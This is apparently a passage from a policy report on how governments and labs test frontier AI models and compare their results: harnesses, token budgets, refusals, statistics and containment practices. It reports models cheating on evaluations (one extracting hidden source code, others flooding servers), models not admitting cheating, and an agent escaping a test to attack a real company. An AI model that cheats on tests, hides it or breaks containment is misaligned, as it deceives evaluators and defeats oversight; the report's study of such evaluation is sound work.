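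| Witness the lab's runs | Weak elicitation and selective reporting | Dangers the lab didn't test for | A few experts who can visit the lab |
| Build separate tests | The lab's blind spots | Mistakes in the lab's own results | Specialists, secure facilities and regular new tasks |
| Use a pool of tasks from several labs | Tests that favour one developer | Dangers no contributor thought of | A trusted keeper and rules for contributors |

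Witnesses can notice things that officials would miss if they only reran the test. Suppose a lab runs a cyber test five times and reports only the lowest score. Officials who reran the test might get a higher score and attribute the difference to chance, whereas a witness would know about the other four runs. Witnessing also suits a small office because the lab supplies the equipment. But the witnesses must be expert enough to recognise when the lab isn't trying hard to elicit the model's capabilities, and a lab could do its trial runs before they arrive.

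The US federal road safety agency runs its own crash tests on cars, shares the data and sets national standards, according to AP. Unlike a crash test, a hacking test can become too easy within months as AI models improve, so a government that builds its own AI tests has to keep replacing them.

A shared pool would spread that burden. If five labs each contributed 20 tasks, officials could score each model on the 80 that its own lab didn't write. They could then use the other 20 to check whether the lab had specially prepared the model for its own tasks. A model that solved 60% of its own lab's tasks and 30% of the rest would look suspicious, unless other labs' models also did better on those 20 tasks.

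The labs would still be competitors, and one might contribute tasks likely to make a rival's model look dangerous. Cooperation also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warned that a recent promise by six companies to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns. A government body that maintained the framework could reduce both problems by choosing the tasks itself.

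A government body with a budget as small as CAISSI's would probably get the most from it by rerunning or witnessing the few tests that decided a lab's verdict, and building new tests only for threats that the government understands better than the lab does. UK AISI can afford to build more.

### Containing a dangerous test

A government that runs cyber tests also has to keep the models from escaping. The attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's tests, and a government office running a similar test could cause a similar incident.

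On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, they fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff ready to respond. | Give agents as little access as possible, and start only when leaders accept the risk |
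| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Set traps that reveal an escaped agent, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down unwanted activity. | Save the model's weights and reasoning, and pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would stop it |
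| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Send timelines to affected organisations, and tell CAISSI and the NSA about near misses |

The practices concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. An agent in a cyber test is told to attack a simulated network, so taking over that network is not a control incident, but breaking out and attacking a real company is.

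The agencies advise testers to expect AI agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. A tester therefore needs disposable, isolated computers, people to monitor each run and a way to stop everything quickly. That would be a heavy burden for an office of about 30 people, which is another reason to witness some tests at the lab. But the government would then rely on the lab's containment, and OpenAI's failed in July.

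### Who should judge the results?

Even if a government builds good tests, someone has to decide what the results mean. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both sets the cyber standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch its errors.

The best defence of the arrangement is that the NSA has secret knowledge of real attacks. A mistake may also do limited harm, since the order makes early access voluntary. But if the NSA wrongly placed a dangerous model below the threshold, the government might lose its chance to examine it before release, and few people outside the agency could spot the mistake.

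Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledged that another layer of review would take time and money, but argued that the burden was manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

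The proposal would make the assessors independent of the labs, since the centres don't depend on the developers for funding. It would do less to make them independent of the government, because the centres already work for the agencies that would use their assessments and may hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is wrong. They could still catch technical mistakes, especially if their findings went to another part of the government as well as to the NSA.

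In Rosen and O'Brien's collection, Theo Bearman, a researcher at the institute, suggested a broader version of this idea, with rules that would give qualified outside evaluators access to new models. Bearman doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number of them. More evaluators could share the work, but not all of them could see the classified benchmark.

The White House has also endorsed outside auditors, although for a different job. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring, each company promised four layers of oversight:

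- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors

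The Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. AP reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. It also reported that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or skip their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role that leaves for government testing.

An auditor could usefully check from inside the company whether staff follow their own procedures, which the government can't easily do now. But under the Accord, auditors would assess whether the controls work, and they would have no capability threshold to apply. An auditor could find that all of OpenAI's monitors were working without considering whether the company should have released the model.

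## Why do results for different developers' models fail to compare?

Nearly every choice testers make, from the software they run to the way they count refusals, can raise or lower a model's score. If two companies make different choices, a gap between their published results may come from the testing rather than the models. Making more attempts reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't remove these systematic differences. For example, a model that always runs out of tokens halfway through a task will fail no matter how many times testers repeat it.

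Most of the good measurements of these effects come from coding and puzzle tests, because labs and governments publish much more about those than about weapons tests. Cyber tests also use harnesses, tools and long runs, so they probably have the same problems, though perhaps not to the same degree.

### The harness

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The test consists of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

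OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained how a test harness's settings can change a model's score. OpenAI's models reason privately before each move. The standard harness discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part, so the model had to keep working out the game from scratch. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised the history when it grew too long. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

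ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run with the adapter, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% result compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

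The standard harness doesn't give Astra the memory that OpenAI's customers have, so 62.7% understates what someone could do with the model in practice. But 99.9% measures Astra together with OpenAI's software, so it can't fairly be compared with a rival's score from the standard harness. ARC Prize now reports both, using the standard harness to compare models with the same minimal software and the adapter to show how well a model does with the software its developer built for it.

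People still compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, only the second of which came from the standard harness. The gap between those scores is 92 points, but it falls to 55 when both models use the standard harness.

Harnesses also make a large difference to results on software engineering tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real faults in software. Among models listed with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was listed with nine harnesses and solved from 168 to 317 of the 500 tasks.

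A poorly suited harness lowers a model's score, by an amount that varies from model to model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent tests in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. Even if every tester used the same harness, readers wouldn't know which model's score it had lowered more.

### The computation budget

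A model that can use more tokens can try more ideas, check its work and recover from mistakes. A tight token budget therefore lowers scores, especially on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needed in the British institute's tests rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones, the institute's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

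The institute summarises the effect of the token budget with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. For the best models at 80% reliability on cyber tasks, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Two labs with equally good models could therefore report very different horizons if they used different token budgets.

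Testing every model with the same inference compute budget would make the results more comparable, but too small a budget could hide real differences. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually pulled further ahead as the budget grew, so stopping every model early would lower the strongest models' scores the most.

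UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, even though the cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them.

CAISI gave every model 1 million tokens for the hacking puzzles in its DeepSeek V4 report. It counts some kinds of token more heavily than others, so this limit isn't directly comparable with the British limits. But the same model could easily look weaker in an American report than in a British one.

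Extra tokens help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, a budget hundreds of times the usual size added only 0.3 points. The effect on written biology questions may be closer to that on the medical test than to that on hacking tasks, but this needs to be checked.

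Testers also have to decide how many answers a model may submit and whether to tell it when one is wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, scores rose by 9 points without feedback and by 25 when the models learned whether each answer was correct. Feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can usually see whether an attack has worked, but much less so for someone with a biology question, who may need weeks in a laboratory to check an answer.

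Even "the same budget" can mean different things, such as equal dollars or equal tokens. CAISI compared what DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini cost to run on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both models solved. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. With equal dollar budgets, V4 could therefore do more work on some benchmarks and GPT-5.4 mini more on others, a difference that would not show up if the budgets were equal in tokens.

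### How testers count cheating

Models sometimes get the right result in a way the test forbids, and testers have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and the estimate changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it scored such results (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

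| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR trusts |

Each of the three rules for scoring a cheating attempt has a weakness. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

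How METR scores cheating attempts also affects how Sol ranks against other companies' models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If METR had counted the cheating attempts as successes, Sol would have appeared far ahead of Opus 4.6.

In an earlier review, CAISI used an AI tool to search its records of past runs and found less cheating, though the amount depended heavily on the test. Cheating produced at least 4.8% of the results on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, but only about 0.3% on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified. In the CVE-Bench cases, models had crashed the target server by flooding it instead of exploiting the intended flaw. This is cheating if the test measures skill at exploiting that flaw, although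 it is still a successful attack from the server owner's point of view.

UK AISI found attempted cheating in every model it checked. According to The Decoder, the three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of cyber runs, compared with 7.8% and 9.1% for the two Anthropic models. A strict rule against cheating would therefore probably lower the OpenAI models' scores slightly more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says staff read the records by hand before publishing any capability results, and that to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results.

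Results sometimes aren't comparable because testers never made the rules clear. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its staff had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify either, and the staff noticed the difference only when they read other testers' records. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. If instructions are ambiguous, a model that reads them loosely can score higher than an equally able model that reads them strictly.

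Shared rules would remove much of this problem if testers could detect when a model broke them. UK AISI found that asking the model isn't enough, because models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

### Refusals and unfinished versions

Testers who mark refusals as failures understate a model's ability, and the error is larger for models that their developers have trained more thoroughly to refuse. Counting refusals as correct can overstate ability, as it did when it added 27 points to Astra's score on hands-on laboratory knowledge.

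Removing safeguards for the test helps, but testers often get only some of them removed. For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their usual filters, but these models were still trained to refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit-writing task. If the other models refused even a few, CAISI's scores understated their lead.

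A common framework could set one rule for scoring refusals, but it could make the models comparable only if every developer supplied a version with the same safeguards removed. That depends on the access each lab grants.

Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Testers who evaluate a model before its release often get a checkpoint that the developer is still improving. After UK AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint. This one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best models' capabilities can change with a later version of the same model.

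An early checkpoint usually looks less capable than the released model will be, but it can look more capable if the developer later trains the model to refuse more requests. Testers can require every developer to say exactly which version it supplied, but any testing done before a model is finished has to use an earlier version.

Even a model that anyone can download can come in more than one version. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less computing power than the full model, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.

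### Who can get the best out of a model?

An outside tester with a week and a generic set-up tends to get less out of a model than the developer's staff, who know it well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that scores from the companies behind the Claude and Gemini models were consistently 2–4% higher than the best results with open-source harnesses. It attributed the gap to choices such as prompts, computing power and how the system picks among candidate answers.

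The loss can be much larger when a tester misses an important setting, as OpenAI's results on the puzzle games showed. OpenAI said low scores had surprised it before and turned out to come from generic harnesses that dropped the model's reasoning. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and budgets.

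The same problem can affect a lab's tests of its competitors' models. Staff who have much more experience with their own model than with a rival's will probably understate the rival model's performance, even if they are trying to be fair. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect, so it is a reason to be careful with a lab's comparison tables but not to dismiss them.

A developer's incentive to score well depends on the test. A high score on a coding test helps a lab sell its coding assistant, but a low score on a weapons test may let it release the model with fewer safeguards. Even if the lab's staff know best how to bring out the model's abilities, they may have less reason to try on the weapons test. An outside tester can therefore get a higher score than the lab, particularly with more time or better specialists.

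A common framework could set how many days and how much computing power testers use on each model, but testers would still know some models better than others, and developers would still know things about their own models that they hadn't written down.

### Leaked and faulty questions

Some benchmarks have problems that changing the harness or budget can't fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, its widely used set of 500 software repairs. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

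The audit covered the most suspicious tasks, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But it still found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly could score as low as 84%. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 89.6% on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark. It probably passed some of the flawed tests, either because its solutions happened to match what they required or because it had memorized the expected solutions.

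Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting some correct repairs, but a model that has seen the leaked answers can pass by reproducing the expected solution from memory. An equally skilled model that writes a different, correct repair can fail. The developer whose training data happened to include more of the answers therefore has an advantage, perhaps without knowing it.

Private tests can give very different results from public ones, as they did for DeepSeek V4. CAISI found GLM-5.2 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 36 points behind on the private PortBench, though here too the kind of work tested may explain part of the difference.

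Making every lab run the same public benchmark wouldn't make their results comparable, because the models' training data would still contain different amounts of it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

### Would one national test suite settle the matter?

A government could write one set of tasks, run every model in the same harness with the same budget, and apply the same rules on cheating and refusals. CAISI already does part of this by using the same type of harness and controlled token budgets for the models it compares. Its conclusions can also hold on other tasks. UK AISI used its own cyber tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6.

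Using one suite would remove a lot of confusion, but identical settings can still favour one developer because developers build some models and harnesses to work together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. A rival model that scored 50% with both harnesses would rank above Opus 4.5 if the test used the standard harness and below it if the test used Claude Code.

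Writing more tasks wouldn't solve this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks to find out how well a ranking of models would carry over to other tasks and harnesses. They measured this with a reliability score from 0 to 1. However many tasks a benchmark has, its reliability can't rise above

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × harness) / n]

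V(model) is how much the models differ on average across harnesses, V(model × harness) is how much a model's standing depends on the harness used, and n is the number of harnesses. The formula leaves out any improvement a harness gives every model equally, because that doesn't change their order.

Suppose the variance from model-harness interaction, V(model × harness), is half the variance between models, V(model). With one harness, reliability can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks the test includes. With two harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8. In the benchmarks Hardy and colleagues studied, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.1.

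They also estimated, on a similar scale, how closely two harnesses would agree when ranking the same models. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Many benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, so the individual estimates are uncertain. But the range is wide enough that officials couldn't assume their chosen harness was neutral without checking.

More encouragingly, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the order of models stayed roughly the same on eight benchmarks when the harness changed. It argued that even a very good harness will rarely lift a weak model past a much stronger one on a hard test. The two findings are compatible if changing the harness often reverses small gaps between models but not large ones. A national suite could then reliably separate leading models from those a year behind, but it might put two leading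 models in the wrong order.

If testers instead give each model the settings that suit it best, the score depends partly on who did the tuning. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that one team entered the same model on the SWE-bench leaderboard with successive versions of its harness and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, a gap of 23 percentage points between the worst and best results. Officials could create a similar gap by accident if they spent a month tuning one company's model and a week on another's. If each lab did its own tuning, the result would depend on the lab's resources and on whether it wanted a high score.

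Officials have to choose between identical and tuned settings according to what they want to know. Identical settings are better for comparing models' strength, as CAISI does when it measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. Officials learn more from tuned settings when they want to know whether someone could use a model to break into a well-defended network, since a capable attacker would look for the best available software. Identical settings don't answer that question because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they can still fail to bring out everything a model can do.

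When the NSA decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409, it needs to know something closer to what an attacker could do with each one. If it ran every model in the same harness, a dangerous model that worked poorly in that harness could fall below the threshold. If it tuned the settings for each model, two equally capable models could end up on different sides of the threshold because its staff had worked harder on one of them. With tuning, the company whose model was covered could fairly complain, but the government would be less likely to miss a dangerous model.

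## How can models from different developers be compared fairly?

Even if testers gave every model the same harness, budget and scoring rules, they could still rank two models in the wrong order by chance, so a fair comparison needs enough attempts to rule out luck. If the models took different tests, testers also have to allow for how hard each test was.

### How many attempts are enough?

On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, so these results don't establish that Mythos is twice as reliable. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that works well with few attempts, runs from about 31% to 83% for Mythos and from about 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5, so both models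 could have a true success rate of 50%.

The two models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance that two equally good models would split those successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5% before they call a difference real.

Suppose the true rates are 60% and 30%, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of attempts they need for each model is roughly

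n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Testers would need about 42 attempts per model, or nearly 50 with Fisher's stricter test. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, they would need about 390.

Repeated attempts soon become expensive. Testers set a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for Kimi K3. At that limit, 42 attempts for each of two models could use 8.4 billion tokens.

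On tests with many shorter tasks, testers can detect smaller differences from the same data by comparing the models task by task. Suppose one model solves 20 of 40 hacking puzzles and another solves 14. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least this large in the totals would appear by chance about 26% of the time. But suppose the second model's 14 puzzles are all among the first model's 20. The models then differ on six puzzles, all solved by the first model. If they were equally capable, the same model would solve all six only about 3% of the time. Testers can't make this comparison when labs publish only total scores.

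### Separating a model's ability from a test's difficulty

Two labs often report results on different tests, so a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or easier questions. Item response theory, which CAISI used to give DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 single scores, can sometimes separate the two. With θ for a model's ability and δ for a question's difficulty, its formula is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

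This is the logistic function. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), so one model's odds are the same multiple of another's however hard the question is.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy set of questions and model B scores 50% on a hard set. These scores alone can't rank the models, because B might be strong or the hard set might not be very hard. If an older reference model scored 70% on the easy set and 20% on the hard one, that would suggest B is stronger, since B beat the reference model by 30 points and A beat it by 10.

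| Model | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 20% |
| Model A | 80% | 30% (predicted) |
| Model B | 90% (predicted) | 50% |

On the easy set, A's odds are 4 and the reference model's are 7/3, so A's are about 1.7 times as high. On the hard set, B's odds are 1 and the reference model's are 1/4, so B's are 4 times as high. B is therefore the stronger model, although its score was 30 points lower. Its odds on any question should be about 2.3 times A's, a lead of about 147 points on CAISI's scale.

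The ranking is only as reliable as the link between the two question sets. If the hard set has 20 questions and the reference model solves 4, its true success rate could be from about 8% to 42%. At 40%, B's odds would be only 1.5 times the reference model's, and A would rank slightly above B. Testers can make the link more reliable by using several reference models and longer question sets.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This is false for a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, and its score will depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains. CAISI's separate cyber score for GLM-5.2 avoids part of this problem.

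Each question must also be equally difficult for models of equal ability. If B's training data contained the answers to the hard set, those questions were easier for B than for the reference model, and B's estimated ability is too high. Refusals make the estimate too low, because the formula counts them as failures.

Another assumption is that results on different questions are independent once ability and difficulty are known. The steps of a long attack aren't independent, because a model stuck at step 17 can't attempt step 18. If testers treated the 32 steps of The Last Ones as 32 separate questions, they would be far too confident in the result.

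The formula can't estimate the ability of a model that solves every task. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is consistent with any ability above a certain level, so the test can show that Astra is ahead but not by how much.

### NIST's report on statistical models

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, in which CAISI and another NIST laboratory argued that testers should state the statistical assumptions behind their scores. According to NIST's *New Report*, the staff tried several methods on results from 22 models on three public benchmarks, which covered science questions, reasoning, and general knowledge in several languages.

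The report distinguishes between two meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions the test is supposed to represent.

Suppose a model always solves the same 20 of 40 hacking puzzles and never the others. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty. But if the 40 puzzles are a random sample of a larger set, its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on that larger set, could be from about 35% to 65%. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a test's questions without being clearly better on similar questions in general. Officials who worry about attacks usually need generalized accuracy, because real targets won't come from the benchmark.

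The distinction also helps testers decide how to spend their budget. If they ask m questions k times each, the variance of the model's average score (the square of its standard error) is

B/m + W/(mk)

B measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and W measures how much its results vary across repeated attempts at the same question. For the model in the example, W is zero, so testers would learn nothing new by repeating the puzzles. If the model instead had a 50% chance of solving each puzzle, B would be zero, and four attempts at each puzzle would be as informative as one attempt at each of four times as many puzzles.

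Real tests fall between these extremes. NIST found two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set consisted of word problems about simple tables. The models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. The other set asked whether arguments were logically valid, and more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question.

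The report estimates these quantities with generalized linear mixed models, a family of methods that includes the ability and difficulty formula. For generalized accuracy, these models gave narrower ranges than simple averages did, but only because they rely on more assumptions. Testers can check some of those assumptions against the data.

NIST also found that question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. A government that wants a "PhD-level" biology test therefore can't rely on the writers' labels to make it equally hard for models. It has to estimate difficulty from the models' results.

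Britain's AI Security Institute has its own method, HiBayES, for the same kind of layered data, in which attempts are repeated within questions, questions are grouped within subjects, and several models take the same tests. The institute says conventional methods ignore this structure and so can make models look more or less capable than they are. HiBayES is meant to work even with fewer than 20 results per test, which would suit cyber ranges. But no method can get much information out of ten attempts, so the result depends heavily on what the tester assumed beforehand.

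### What NIST asks testers to do

About three weeks before the statistical report, CAISI published AI 800-2, a draft guide to running the tests. It covers only automated benchmarks, which software or another model can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and said CAISI expected to write voluntary guides for other types of test later.

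The draft divides the work into choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. One of its main recommendations, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), is that before testing, evaluators write down which ability they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only stands in for it. A biology question set, for example, would usually only stand in for practical skill.

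Evaluators designing a test procedure should consider comparability between models, relevance to real use, cost, and ways to prevent cheating. The draft treats internet access as an especially important choice. Reports should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

These are sensible rules, but the identical settings needed to compare models conflict with the tuned settings needed to make results relevant to a real attack. A lab and a government body could both follow the guide and still publish results that can't be compared, though readers could see why.

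Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises another issue, the reliability of AI agents, and presents its researchers' work on it. Reliability matters for comparisons because two models with the same average score can behave very differently. One might solve the same half of the tasks on every attempt, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task. An attacker who can keep trying would complete more tasks with the second model.

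NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the draft in July 2026. The network brings together government testing bodies from several countries. Its document also covers automated tests, and adds advice on finding bugs in the test software and on elicitation experiments, in which testers vary prompts and settings to see how much more a model can do. If the network's members followed the same advice, American and British results would be easier to compare.

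Neither guide covers trials that measure how much a model helps people. The American centre, by then called CAISSI, published a separate draft for these trials on 24 November 2026. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801 and is open for comment until 22 February.

Uplift is even harder to compare between labs than test scores, because it depends on the people in the trial. Suppose one lab recruits undergraduates, of whom 10% succeed with the internet alone and 30% with its model. Another recruits doctoral students, of whom 40% succeed with the internet alone and 60% with its model. Both models add 20 percentage points, but the first triples the success rate and the second raises it by half. Because the volunteers differ, the trials can't show which model is more helpful.

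The fair way to compare two developers' models is to test both in one trial, randomly assigning volunteers to use one of the models or the internet alone. Such a trial needs many volunteers when few people succeed at the task. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 volunteers in each group, or about 1,300 in all. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 volunteers. A government might be able to pay for a trial of the necessary size occasionally, but not for every new model.

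### Reference models, budget curves and private questions

Testers can use reference models to check their set-up and to link different tests. If they test an older model alongside a new one, a fault that affects both equally will distort their scores but leave their order much the same. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, K3 led GLM-5.2 by 8 points on ExploitBench. Using GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's earlier report instead would give a lead of nearly 11 points.

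A downloadable model makes a particularly good reference because testers can keep an unchanged copy for years, whereas a company may update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Testers would still have to add newer reference models from time to time, since an old one that fails every task can't show whether anything has changed.

Testers can also report scores at several token budgets. Suppose model A solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 35% with 10 million and 38% with 100 million, while model B solves 20%, 40% and 60%. Model A ranks first at the smallest budget, and model B ranks first at the two larger ones. Both rankings are correct, and a reader who sees all the scores can choose the budget that matches the attacker they worry about.

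Plotting a curve of success rate against token budget needn't take much more compute than measuring a single score at the highest budget. If testers record how many tokens each successful attempt used, they can work out how many attempts would have succeeded under a lower limit. The result is only approximate if the model knows its budget, because it might have worked faster under a tighter one.

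Held-out questions address the problem of leaked answers, and NIST uses them in its July 2026 programme, which Kelley calls the AI Technology Evaluation. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme begins with vision language models, which work with images as well as text. The programme is therefore a useful trial of held-out questions, but it doesn't yet compare models on weapons or hacking.

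Private questions also become less private each time they are used on a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the questions pass through those servers. Testers can ask the developer to delete them, but can't easily check whether it has. Testers can also replace some questions each year and compare scores on the old and new ones. If one company's model does much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, and other models don't, the answers to the old questions have probably leaked.

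### Shared reporting and cross-testing

Labs could make their results much easier to compare, without changing any tests, by reporting how they ran them. In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for this purpose, called STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It starts with chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template for developers to fill in. The standard covers topics such as how a test relates to a real threat, how testers scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same questions.

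If two labs filled in this template for the Virology Capabilities Test, a reader could see that one had counted refusals as correct and the other had left them out. The reader still couldn't convert one score into the other without results for each question, but would know not to treat a gap of a few points as a difference between the models.

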